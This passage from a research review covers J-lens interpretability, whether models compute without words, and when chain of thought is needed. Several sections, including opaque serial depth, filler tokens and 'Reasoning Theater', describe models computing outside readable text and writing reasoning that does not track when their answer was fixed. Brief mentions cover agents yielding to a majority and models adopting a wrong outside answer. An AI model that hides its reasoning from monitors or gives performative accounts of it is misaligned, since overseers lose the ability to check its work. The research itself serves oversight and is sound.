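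The agreement axis is the least certain case. Sonnet 4.5 can choose words that fit a singular or plural clause while the name of that property is mostly inactive, which suggests that it doesn't rely on the word "plural". But Schiffman found the axis by measuring how activations affect the scores of "is", "are", "was" and "were". The J-lens also finds its directions from effects on token scores, so the axis could lie close to the difference between the J-lens vectors for "are" and "is". In that case, agreement would depend on unspoken verbs, though not on the name of a grammatical category.

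*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that low-level syntactic and bookkeeping features dominate among the sparse autoencoder features that don't align with the J-space. Routine computation would be expected to use this kind of information, but the finding doesn't show which tasks fail without these features. Researchers could investigate this by using Huang and Hahn's method to divide a model's activations into subspaces, checking which ones the J-lens can read, and then ablating the unreadable ones to see which routine tasks stop working.

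## Is the division real, or does it come from the measuring method?

Researchers can conclude that a model counts characters or chooses verbs without words only if they assume that the J-lens would have shown any words the model used. But the lens can detect only single tokens and works poorly at some layers. Researchers outside Anthropic have also reproduced only part of what Gurnee and colleagues found, and some critics think the results have a simpler explanation.

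### Concepts that no single token names

The J-lens has a vector for "black" but none for "black hole". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* gives an example in which Llama 3.1 8B had to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The model should identify a black hole before it answers "event horizon", but the only sign of this in the lens's list was "black", in eighth place. A researcher reading this could easily conclude that the model had done the step without words.

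A routine task could involve such a phrase. For example, to break lines, a model might use something like "nearly at the end of the line" instead of a number, and no single token means that. The objection is weaker for a passage's language, because the lens did find the word for that language.

Gurnee and colleagues built two extensions for longer concepts. The Template Lens uses whole-word directions like those for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven. It can find only the 12,800 concepts on a fixed list. For the Oracle Lens, they trained additional models to describe an activation in free-form phrases, which removes the need for a list but takes far more computing time.

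*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* proposes the Concept Lens, a method that requires less computation. It takes high-ranking tokens from the J-lens as possible first words and has the model complete each one into a phrase that fits the prompt. It then places each phrase in a neutral text, records the activations there, and measures how closely they match the original activation. The researchers tested it on 2,400 questions, each with an unnamed intermediate concept two to four tokens long. Averaged over five open models, the right phrase reached the top ten for 36.6% of the questions, compared with 21.7% for a Template Lens with three times the original number of concepts.

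Most of the failures occurred because the right phrase was not among the candidates. When the researchers added it, it reached the top ten in 80–99% of cases, depending on the model. They also swapped one phrase's direction for another's. In 16–59% of trials, depending on the model, the expected new answer entered the ten most likely outputs and the old one dropped out, compared with less than 2% for random directions.

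Models therefore use concepts that the ordinary J-lens can't identify. The test questions all required two steps, so they don't show whether this also happens in routine tasks. A direct test of the objection would be to apply the Concept Lens to text with a fixed line width and include phrases about the end of a line among the candidates.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes a related finding in Qwen 3.6 27B, whose vocabulary contains many Chinese tokens. A single Chinese token can represent a whole phrase. Tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence" were active at the end of ambiguous sentences, such as crossword clues and lines of verse. When Neel Nanda and two colleagues pushed the activations away from these tokens, the model replied to "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" with nutritional advice instead of recognising the pun.

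These results are preliminary. The researchers chose the example replies by hand, and simply ablating the tokens had little effect. But if the results are right, a model with a mostly English vocabulary may do the same step while the lens shows nothing.

Other information may be missing from the J-space because a list of words can't express it. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" contain the same words, so a model also has to represent which animal did the chasing. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) fitted probes for this information about who did what, called role-filler binding, in Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.6 models. The probes did no better on the J-space part of the activations than on a matched random subspace. Across a wide range of settings for one type of probe, accuracy reached at most 64.5% on the J-space part and 67.8–72.4% on random subspaces.

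This counts against the idea that a better reading of single words would recover everything the lens misses. However, a phrase such as "the dog is chasing" could represent the pairing, and the study did not test phrases.

### Layers where the lens shows noise

The J-lens gives mostly noise in early layers, either because those layers contain no unspoken words or because the lens fails there. In *R-lens: Making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026) argue for the second explanation. Backpropagation has to pass through all the later layers to reach the early ones, and errors build up along the way. Their R-lens reduces these errors by treating some parts of the calculation as constant, such as the factor that rescales activations during normalisation.

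On the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens showed it only at layer 14. At the word "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest models, but its advantage grew with model size.

Blank and colleagues also ablated the direction for the intermediate answer on 30 two-hop questions. In nearly all the models they tested, removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy much more than removing the J-lens direction. This supports Nanda's view that the J-space only approximates the working memory a model uses. A model may therefore still rely on words for a task it can do with the J-lens words removed.

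The problem is most serious for line-breaking, where much of the counting happens in early layers. The lens detects numbers when a question asks for them, but this is evidence of its reliability only in the middle layers. Running the R-lens on an open model that breaks lines well would help settle the question.

A character count is also hard for the J-lens to find because it changes with every token, and averaging over positions favours steadier information. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* confirmed this preference in several open models. Fourier analysis breaks a signal down into slow and fast waves, and the average keeps only the part with zero frequency. The paper proposes weighting positions differently so that the lens can select a faster wave. It has shown this selectivity only in a toy task, but such a lens would be a fairer test of whether the running count is related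 to words.

### What other researchers have reproduced

Nanda's group repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, with mixed results:

| Experiment | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Opposites and similar questions in other languages | Reproduced, both by reading the words and by swapping them |
| Misspelled words | Reproduced |
| Unnamed concepts suggested by a passage | Low scores, but related words ranked high |
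| Naming a concept | Weak but positive effect |
| Thinking of a concept on request | Moderate success |
| Blocks of similar layers | Present but less distinct |
| Two-hop facts | Swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate |
| Rhymes and arithmetic | Not reproduced |

The two-hop result matters because Gurnee and colleagues relied mainly on comparing swaps of the intermediate with swaps of the answer to argue that the intermediate comes first. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. They had to be simple enough for Qwen to answer without written steps, and they included pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions may be closely related. He says the failures on rhymes and arithmetic may be due to mistakes by his group or to a weaker model. These explanations are reasonable, but he hasn't tested them.

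The Concept Lens results support the idea that Qwen 3.6 27B is a difficult case. Its success rate for swapped intermediates was 16%, the lowest of the five open models. The next lowest was 38%, in Llama 3.1 8B. Two-step reasoning through intermediates that can be put into words therefore seems to occur in several model families, though its strength varies a lot.

The J-lens's advantage over the logit lens also varies between models. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, used both lenses to look for the intermediate fact connecting two steps of a question. In two Qwen models, the J-lens detected this fact many layers before the logit lens did. In a Gemma model, both lenses detected it only near the output.

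The experiments that matter most for routine computation have had the least outside testing. The tests on passage language and line width are missing from the table, and the other studies mainly concern intermediates in reasoning. The results on the Spanish passage therefore still seem to come from Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone. Checking them would take little effort, since it requires only a ready-made lens and an open model that writes Spanish and French and knows some authors who wrote in each language.

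### Hoel's criticism of the layer division

Gurnee and colleagues divide a model into early layers that process the input, middle layers that hold the workspace, and final layers that prepare the output. The consciousness researcher Erik Hoel criticizes this division in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, an article in his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective. The lens also finds words in the final layers, and Hoel objects that the researchers have no principled reason for excluding those layers from the workspace. He quotes their admission that the judgement behind the boundary between the middle and final layers was "somewhat post-hoc".

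Part of the evidence for the division comes from a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two layers arrange the vocabulary. For each layer ℓ, researchers put all the J-lens vectors into the rows of a matrix and subtract their average, which gives *X*ₗ. The similarity of layers ℓ and *m* is

CKA(ℓ, *m*) = ‖*X*ₗᵀ*X*ₘ‖² ÷ (‖*X*ₗᵀ*X*ₗ‖ × ‖*X*ₘᵀ*X*ₘ‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value of 1 means that the words have the same arrangement relative to each other in both layers, even if the whole arrangement has rotated. On a chart of all pairs of layers, a run of similar layers shows up as a bright square.

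Sonnet 4.5's chart has three clear squares. Hoel sees no sharp division into three in charts that someone else made for open models, but he says he doesn't want to "lean too heavily" on an analysis that isn't his and isn't an exact replication. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the transition is more gradual in some models, and that including only some of the layers makes it look sharper than it is.

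Later studies partly support Hoel. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* compared nine open models that process both images and text, and found a division that resembled the original overall but was less distinct in some models, such as Gemma 3 12B. The Concept Lens study chose a middle band for each of its five models before testing. The bands all ended between 91% and 94% of the model's depth, close to the 92% for Sonnet 4.5. Their starting points varied much more, with four at 12–15% and the one in Llama 3.3 70B at about 43%.

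The number of bands also depends on the lens. On Qwen 3.6 27B, Blank and colleagues found four or five bands with the J-lens but only two or three with the R-lens. Since the model was the same, at least some of the J-lens's boundaries must come from the method.

However, the claim about routine computation does not depend on sharp blocks of layers. The tests on passage language and line width compared different tasks in the same model with the same lens, so a blurred boundary between layers would not explain why a swap changed the answer about an author but not the language of the continuation.

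### Is the J-space only a measure of what a model can report?

Hoel's deeper objection is that the method is circular. The lens finds directions by their average effect on what a model says, and he calls the result "smeared reportability". On this view, we should expect a model to be able to report what is in the J-space. He thinks the other findings have similarly modest explanations. For example, broadcast might mean only that later layers are more likely to use information that the model can easily report.

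Hoel is right that the reporting experiments could hardly have turned out otherwise. But the definition of the lens doesn't guarantee the changed authors or the redirected two-hop answers, so those experiments could have failed.

Much of his article concerns consciousness, and his argument is stronger there. If a theory equates consciousness with the ability to report, and researchers also use reports to decide what is conscious, no experiment could show that the theory is wrong. But whether a model breaks lines without number words doesn't depend on any theory of consciousness.

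A reader commenting on the article as an AI researcher argued that the workspace framing "adds no predictive content", because any network that chains steps efficiently should store intermediate results in a form that many later parts can reuse. Nanda's explanation of shared directions doesn't need a theory of the brain either. The workspace hypothesis seemed to him to make useful predictions, but he warns that it is easy to read too much into an analysis made after the results are known.

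In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) see several close similarities between Claude and the human workspace. They wrote their commentary over several rounds of discussion with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, while Anthropic was still revising its report, partly in response to their questions. Some tests were therefore based on global workspace theory from the start. The theory predicts that the workspace has limited capacity, which efficient reuse alone doesn't require, but the interference tests gave mixed results.

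Efficiency and the workspace theory lead us to expect almost the same thing for routine computation. Efficiency would explain the division without a workspace theory, so it is not a reason to doubt that the division exists.

### A sharp boundary or a gradual one

In its summary, Anthropic says that Claude can report what is in the J-space and calls other representations "less reportable", which suggests a difference of degree. The experiments fit this, because swapping only the part of a concept outside the J-space still occasionally brought the new concept into the model's top five outputs.

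The size of the J-space also depends on how many J-lens vectors researchers choose to allow at a time, because more vectors can reproduce more of any activation. A computation that lies outside the J-space with 25 vectors might therefore lie partly inside it with 100.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, checked this for one kind of decision. They gave models a question together with an answer from an outside source, such as a calculator reporting 137 for 4 × 28 + 15 (the correct answer is 127). Models often adopted an answer that they had correctly rejected when asked only to check it. In Llama, they located the internal state that determines whether the model adopts the answer, and used the J-lens to split it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part carried none of the causal effect at any size they tried, from 5 vectors to 200. They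 found the same separation in Qwen.

At least for this state, then, the division doesn't depend on where researchers set the limit. Nobody seems to have published the same check for a routine task, although varying the number of vectors in the language and line-width experiments would be straightforward.

Global workspace theory makes a further claim about sharpness, which is that information enters the workspace completely or not at all. Neuroscientists call this ignition. *The Ignition Index* (2026) describes it with a curve that gives the probability of entry for a signal of strength *s*:

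*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(*s* − *s*₀)))

Here *s*₀ is the threshold and β sets the steepness. If the threshold is 0.5, raising the strength from 0.4 to 0.6 raises the probability from 12% to 88% when β = 20, but only from 40% to 60% when β = 4. According to the theory, the steep curve in the brain comes partly from activity that loops back and amplifies itself. A forward pass has no such loops, so *The Ignition Index* uses the sequence of layers in place of time and calls this an imperfect substitute.

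The best evidence for ignition in a language model comes from a test by Gurnee and colleagues. They blended two countries and saw the activation jump from one to the other in the middle layers. Hoel's simpler explanation is that the model settles on one interpretation of an ambiguous input. The test can't rule this out, because it shows a switch between two countries, not a single concept going from absent to present.

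*A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) describes a more careful design, in which researchers would train a linear classifier at one layer to distinguish the two ends of a scale, freeze it, and apply it to inputs in between. Because the classifier is linear, it can't create a jump of its own. The results are to appear in a separate report. In a further test, researchers would gradually strengthen one concept and check whether the model becomes able to name it and to reason with it at the same strength. If so, a sharp boundary would be more plausible. If naming came first, "inside" and "outside" would be rough labels for the ends of a continuous range.

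### Which tasks will need the J-space?

Gurnee and colleagues admit that they can't yet predict which tasks need the J-space. They propose that a task needs it when the context selects which circuit receives an intermediate result, but newer studies show that this proposal settles little.

The decision to adopt an outside answer is an example. One could argue that a private format is enough because the decision is used only to settle the output. But one could equally argue that the decision needs flexible access because it depends on the question, the source and the proposed answer. Kawada and Kellis's result fits the first argument, but the second would have explained the opposite result.

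Role-filler binding is a harder case for the proposal. After "The dog chased the cat", a model may have to say who did the chasing or who was chased, or translate the sentence. The context determines how the model uses the roles, yet *A Bag of Concepts?* found no more information about them in the J-space than in a random subspace. Perhaps the model uses attention to retrieve the roles from the sentence when it needs them. If so, the criterion also has to distinguish information a model can look up again in the text from information it has to hold as unspoken words.

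To test this properly, researchers could trace how many circuits in an open model read a result, predict from this which tasks depend on unspoken words, and only then make the swaps. Somebody who doesn't know the predictions should choose the tasks, so that they aren't all clear cases.

The test would also need more than ablation. He and Wu built models in which information could travel between modules either through a shared workspace or by a second route. Ablating (switching off) the workspace had almost no effect, which suggested that the models hardly needed it. But replacing a message in the workspace with one from another input changed the answers, which showed that the models were using it. A language model could likewise use unspoken words for a routine task and still do the task well after losing them.

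## When must a model write its steps out?

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) points out that in a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, text is the only route from later layers back to earlier ones. If a model works out "spider" in layer 40 but doesn't write it down, the word can't get back to layer 10.

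A model has to write its steps out when a problem needs more steps in a row than the model's layers can perform. The number of steps that must be done in a row is the problem's serial depth, which can be small even when the problem is long.

### Shuffling five cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row, A B C D E, and a list gives instructions for rearranging them:

- Swap the first two cups: B A C D E
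- Move the last cup to the front: E B A C D
- Swap the second and third cups: E A B C D

The order of the instructions matters, because swapping the first two would give A E B C D instead of E B A C D.

A model that writes down the arrangement after each instruction makes only one change per line, however long the list is. A model that has to give the final arrangement immediately has too few layers to go through a thousand instructions one by one, but it could merge them in pairs. Two consecutive instructions amount to a single rearrangement, which the model can work out without knowing where the cups are. Merging a thousand instructions in pairs leaves 500, merging those leaves 250, and after ten rounds only one rearrangement is left. A million instructions would take 20 rounds.

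The number of rounds grows slowly with the length of the list, but a model's number of layers is fixed. Any given model will therefore fail on a long enough list unless a much better shortcut exists, and a standard conjecture in complexity theory implies that none does.

Some long calculations have a much better shortcut. A model can work out whether a list of numbers adds up to an odd or even total by using attention to collect contributions from all positions at once. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on this problem and on combining rearrangements. One layer was enough for the odd-or-even problem. To combine rearrangements, the models needed only a few layers if they wrote out their steps. Otherwise, they needed a great many layers or failed altogether.

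Counting the characters in a line is also a sum, which helps explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku can do most of it in its first two layers. A model can continue a routine task like this for thousands of tokens without needing to write out any steps.

### What the theorems establish

Theorists compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve if the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length *n*. Each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or a majority vote, and can take any number of inputs. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that essentially all known results place transformers without written steps inside TC⁰.

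The cup problem is among the hardest problems in a class called NC¹, whose circuits can grow deeper in proportion to log *n*, as the number of merging rounds does. If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, as most theorists believe, no transformer can solve the cup problem for lists of every length without writing out steps.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what different numbers of written steps add:

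| Written steps for an input of length *n* | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | Only problems that need memory proportional to log *n* |
| Proportional to *n* | Every problem that a finite-state machine can solve, and perhaps some others |
| Up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

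A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. The cup problem needs 120 states, one for each arrangement, so a model can solve it with a number of written steps proportional to the length of the list. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help.

Their proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer. Each written token records one step of the machine. On the next pass, attention retrieves the necessary information from earlier tokens, and the layers compute the next step. A model with a fixed number of layers can therefore imitate *t* steps by writing *t* tokens.

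The limits in the table assume that the model's numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. The proofs of what written steps make possible also assume that attention gives equal weight to the positions it selects, that a position can't attend to itself, and that each layer can normalise a chosen part of its input separately. Real models differ somewhat on all three of these points.

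Li and colleagues fixed the precision at a constant number of bits, which is closer to practice. Without written steps, transformers with this precision can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits lack majority gates. With *T* written steps, they can solve any problem that a circuit of about *T* gates can, if the size of their vectors grows with log *n*.

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. They also concern inputs of unlimited length, so they don't establish whether a particular model will fail after 20 rearrangements or 2,000.

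Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth as the longest chain of simple operations, such as adding two numbers, between one readable piece of text and the next, and they calculated upper limits on it for actual models. For Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, the chain has at most 4,370 + 8 log₂*T* operations when the text has *T* tokens. The limit is 4,490 at the model's maximum text length, and doubling the length adds only eight. A chain of 4,490 operations allows far fewer than 4,490 steps of reasoning, because even adding up a thousand numbers in pairs takes a chain of ten operations.

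Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, compared open-weight models on a related measure. Models' scores correlated strongly with their number of layers and have grown slowly in recent years.

A different architecture could change this quickly. DiffusionGemma generates text by refining it over up to 48 rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the upper bound on its opaque serial depth at 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if people can't interpret what passes between the rounds, and at 1.1 times if they can.

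### How much can models do when they answer at once?

Many models fail at questions with only two steps, far below any limit their layers could impose. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni and colleagues (2024) trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, so that the models couldn't have memorised the combined answers. Without written steps, the models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with one they already knew. Both tasks took the same number of steps, so whether a model must write its steps out also depends on how it learned the facts.

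Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tested newer models on natural facts in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*. In one three-step question, the model had to name the state flower of the *n*th state to join the US, where *n* is Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod. Greenblatt chose questions for which always guessing the most common answer would succeed less than 5% of the time.

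Gemini 3 Pro answered this question correctly. It got 46% of the two-step questions and 18% of the three-step questions right. Its scores rose to 60% and 34% when the prompt also contained the irrelevant numbers from 1 to 300. With those numbers in the prompt, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. GPT-4, released in 2023, got 9.7% and 3.9% at best. On four-step questions, every model performed at or near chance.

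The Gemini results are less certain than the others, because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt started the model's answer for it and marked as wrong any response that came back with reasoning. This unusual set-up may have lowered the scores. There is also a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without the service returning the text, which would have raised the scores.

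The models do better when the steps don't depend on each other. In 2023, Leo Gao predicted that future models would continue to struggle with combining facts, and he proposed two test questions. The easier one is to add uranium's atomic number to the age at which Euler died. A model can look up both numbers at the same time, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly in all 128 trials.

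The harder question is which element's atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The model must add 76 + 6 = 82 before it can look up element 82, which is lead. Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly 80% of the time with the extra numbers in the prompt and 20% without them. Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed every time.

Retrieving facts from the weights seems to be a large part of the difficulty. When Greenblatt supplied tables of all possible answers to each step, Opus 4.5 only had to find matching entries. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, the model answered two- and three-step questions perfectly and more than 75% of four-step questions correctly. Its layers can therefore perform four dependent look-ups in a row.

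A model may retrieve a fact only in certain layers, so an intermediate result that arrives after those layers comes too late to be used in retrieving the next fact. Biran and colleagues found evidence for this, as described in *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026). In the models they studied, the first fact emerged in early layers and the second in later ones. Copying an activation from a late layer back into an early layer corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. In an ordinary run, without this copying, writing out the intermediate result returns it to the early layers.

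Mathematics problems give a broader measure. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Greenblatt estimated that Opus 4.5, when it answers immediately, has a 50% chance of solving a problem that takes a person 3.5 minutes. That time had doubled about every nine months across successive models. The human times are rough because a language model estimated them.

If these models gained layers as slowly as open-weight ones did, most of this improvement must come from using the layers better. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones can probably do more without writing out their steps.

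### Tokens that say nothing

Filler tokens, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, give a model more positions to process but no information about the question. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau et al., 2024) notes that the older models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler on common benchmarks, although small models trained to use filler could replace written reasoning with it on certain tasks.

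Brauer and colleagues found that two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, benefit from filler without any such training:

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | not given |
| Two facts | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| A letter in a name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana, in India | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
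| A chain of equations | *ab* = 51 and *da* = 2*ab* − 21; what is 3*da* − 79? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Filler made of dots, numbers in order or letters in order helped about equally, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question didn't help. Qwen 3 480B improved slightly on the letter task but not on addition, so the effect doesn't hold for all large models.

Filler lets the model do more work in parallel but does not significantly increase serial depth. Layer 20 at a dot can read only what the layers below it have computed, so the longest chain of steps still ends at the model's last layer. In the chain of equations, each equation depends on the one before, but the chain is short enough for the model's layers. The gain from filler there probably comes from the extra positions making each step more reliable.

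Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens to DeepSeek V3 as it added two facts, to see what happens at the dots. The first fact was clearest at the first few dots and the second at later ones. Their sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both facts were still there but the sum was missing, so the error was in the addition.

The dots also affect the answer. The researchers paired questions that added the same number to different facts, then copied the stored information that attention reads at the filler positions from the first question into the second. With 100 dots, the first question's answer rose from a typical rank of 96th to 11th among the model's possible outputs for the second question, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The filler positions therefore carry information specific to the question, although replacing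 it usually isn't enough to make the model give the other question's answer.

This unwritten reasoning still seems to involve words. On the two-fact task, a Jacobian lens for DeepSeek V3 showed the two facts and their sum most clearly at the same layers and positions as the logit lens did. However, the copying experiment replaced everything stored at the dots, so it doesn't show that the model used the number words in particular.

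Repeating the question also helps, although it adds no information. When Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to add two numerical facts, with no worked examples, five repeats raised its accuracy from 64.7% to 84.7%. Every token in the second copy can attend to the whole question, including the words that follow that token in the question.

A model can produce the filler itself. The researchers asked Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason, to write filler instead of reasoning in words, and it did so in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on chains of equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with 25 numbers. The model's text then contains none of the steps, but its length still contributes to the answer.

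### Written steps when the unspoken words are gone

Filler gives a model more room for unspoken results, whereas writing out steps seems to reduce how many it has to hold. The best evidence is that ablating the strongest unspoken words hurt Claude Sonnet 4.5 much less on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when it wrote out its steps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* interprets this as the model "externalizing onto the page" what it would otherwise carry in the J-space.

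The calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 shows how this could work. A model that answers immediately has to keep 21 active until later layers double it, and the ablation can remove it in the meantime. If the model has already written "4 + 17 = 21", attention can fetch 21 from the text at any later step.

But the model may still use unspoken words within each step. The ablation leaves alone any token the model is likely to write next, so it doesn't remove "21" just before the model writes it. It can remove "21" when the model answers directly, because the model is then never about to write that number.

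A comparison by Brauer and colleagues fits this more limited interpretation. They looked at where DeepSeek V3 represented each intermediate value while solving chains of equations. With filler, the values appeared in the same order through the layers as when the model answered immediately, but spread over more positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it. Writing may therefore shorten the time the model has to hold a result before stating it, without removing the need for unwritten computation.

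### Do the written steps produce the answer?

Models also write out steps that they don't need. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The easier set, MMLU-Redux, mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

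The researchers checked in three ways whether the answer was already available at successive points in each piece of written reasoning. They used a probe to predict the model's final choice from its activations up to that point. They cut the reasoning short and made the model choose. They also had another language model read the text and judge which answer, if any, it had reached.

On the easy questions, the probe and the forced choice were accurate from the beginning, long before the reader could identify an answer. For a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe gave one option more than 90% probability before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

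On the hard questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the reader's accuracy changed as the text progressed, where 0 means the rates were the same. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easy set and 0.012 on the hard one. The two values were closer for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 on the easy set and 0.227 on the hard one.

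The forced choice is better evidence than the probe because it shows that the model can give the answer, not only that its activations predict it. A forced choice at the very start of the reasoning is an answer without written steps, so these models could have answered most of the easy questions immediately. Sonnet 4.5 also kept its score on MMLU, the test the easy questions come from, when it lost its strongest unspoken words. Questions of this kind may depend little on either written steps or unspoken words, although the two results come from different models.

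Whether a question needs written steps also depends on the model's size, and a small model can need them where a large one does not. In smaller relatives of DeepSeek-R1, the probe was less accurate at the start of the reasoning on easy questions. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, its accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half.

*The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) measured how much it helps models to continue from the start of an earlier piece of reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-OSS scored 78.3% with no earlier reasoning, 81.7% with the first tenth, and 87.1% with the first half. On MATH, an easier benchmark, models already scored about 88% with no earlier reasoning, and the first tenth added little. This supports the contrast between easy and hard questions, although GPT-OSS answered most of the hard ones correctly without the earlier text.

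Stopping the reasoning early is a more direct test of whether the rest was necessary. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident, which saved 68% of the tokens on the easy set and kept 97% of the accuracy. On the hard set, stopping at 80% confidence saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. The model needed some written reasoning for the hard questions, but often not all of it.

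Some of the writing does reflect a change in the model's answer. On a question about Python, the probe at first predicted the answer that is correct in Python 2. After DeepSeek-R1 wrote that the question was about Python 3, both the text and the probe's prediction switched to the right answer. When the probe was at least 90% confident throughout an easy question, reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking were about half as frequent. However, the researchers did not find that the written change consistently came before or after the internal one.

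Even on very hard questions, models continue writing long after they have settled on an answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) tracked the answer models would give at each point in their reasoning on GPQA-Diamond, problems from the 2026 AIME mathematics competition, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. On average, 32–67% of the reasoning tokens came after the last change of answer. Not all of that text is wasted, because the last change can be identified only in hindsight, and some of the later text may be checking that could have changed the answer again.

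## Does practice move a computation out of the verbal channel?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 breaks lines at the right width with almost no number words active, but researchers tested only the finished model. It may never have used number words for this task, or it may have used them early in training and then stopped. Only experiments that vary the amount of training can distinguish these possibilities.

A model that stops writing out its steps may still go through them internally, with or without unspoken words. Or it may have memorised the answers, in which case the computation hasn't moved, because the model no longer does it.

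### What practice does in people

The psychologist Gordon Logan proposed that practice replaces a procedure with memory. In his instance theory, which Speelman and Shadbolt (2018) describe in *The role of awareness of repetition during the development of automaticity*, each attempt at a task leaves a memory of the problem and its answer. On the next attempt, the person tries to remember the answer while also working it out, and uses whichever result comes first. A child who first solves 4 × 6 by adding 6 + 6 + 6 + 6 eventually remembers 24 before finishing the sum.

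In a 1993 experiment by Lassaline and Logan, four people repeatedly counted the same patterns of 6 to 11 dots. At first, they took longer when there were more dots. By about the fourth session, they answered as quickly for 11 dots as for 6, presumably because they recognised each pattern. If so, they would have to go back to counting when they saw a new pattern.

Practice might instead keep the procedure but reduce the computation it requires. *The multiple effects of practice* (Haith and Krakauer, 2018) explains these effects as caching, or storing the result of a frequent computation for instant use. A person can cache a whole response or only one step towards it. For example, a driver who sees a red light decides to stop and then chooses the brake pedal. If the driver has cached only the first step, swapping the pedals causes no trouble, but the driver will keep stopping at red lights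 even if red comes to mean "go".

If a language model has memorised answers, it should fail on new problems of the same kind, and changing an intermediate result inside it should not affect its answer. We should see the opposite on both tests if it has instead learned a procedure that takes less computation.

In *On what it means to automatize a rule*, Kovacs and Ashby (2022) investigated what becomes automatic. Over 14 sessions, 29 people each sorted 8,400 striped discs into two categories. The tilt of the stripes determined the category, and their width was irrelevant. In a final session, some people saw discs with new stripe widths and others saw new tilts. The same rule still worked for both groups, and the new tilts were easier to sort.

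For part of that session, the participants also had to remember the values and sizes of two digits. This extra task did not significantly slow the people who saw new widths, but it slowed those who saw new tilts by more than 100 milliseconds. If the rule had become automatic, people should have applied it to new tilts just as easily. Kovacs and Ashby conclude that practice had linked the familiar tilts directly to a button press. Participants could still apply the rule to unfamiliar tilts with high accuracy, but doing so took attention.

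This result fits neither account exactly. The automatic response carried over to new widths, so people had learned more than a set of individual pictures, but they had not automated the general rule. It is also uncertain how verbal the rule was to begin with. The participants discovered it by trial and error, and Kovacs and Ashby note that monkeys also learn rules about one feature more easily than rules that combine two.

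People in the experiment kept access to the rule after it had stopped producing their responses. This still suggests that researchers should consider that a model could keep a word active, or be able to report it, long after training has made the word unnecessary for the task.

### Removing the written steps during training

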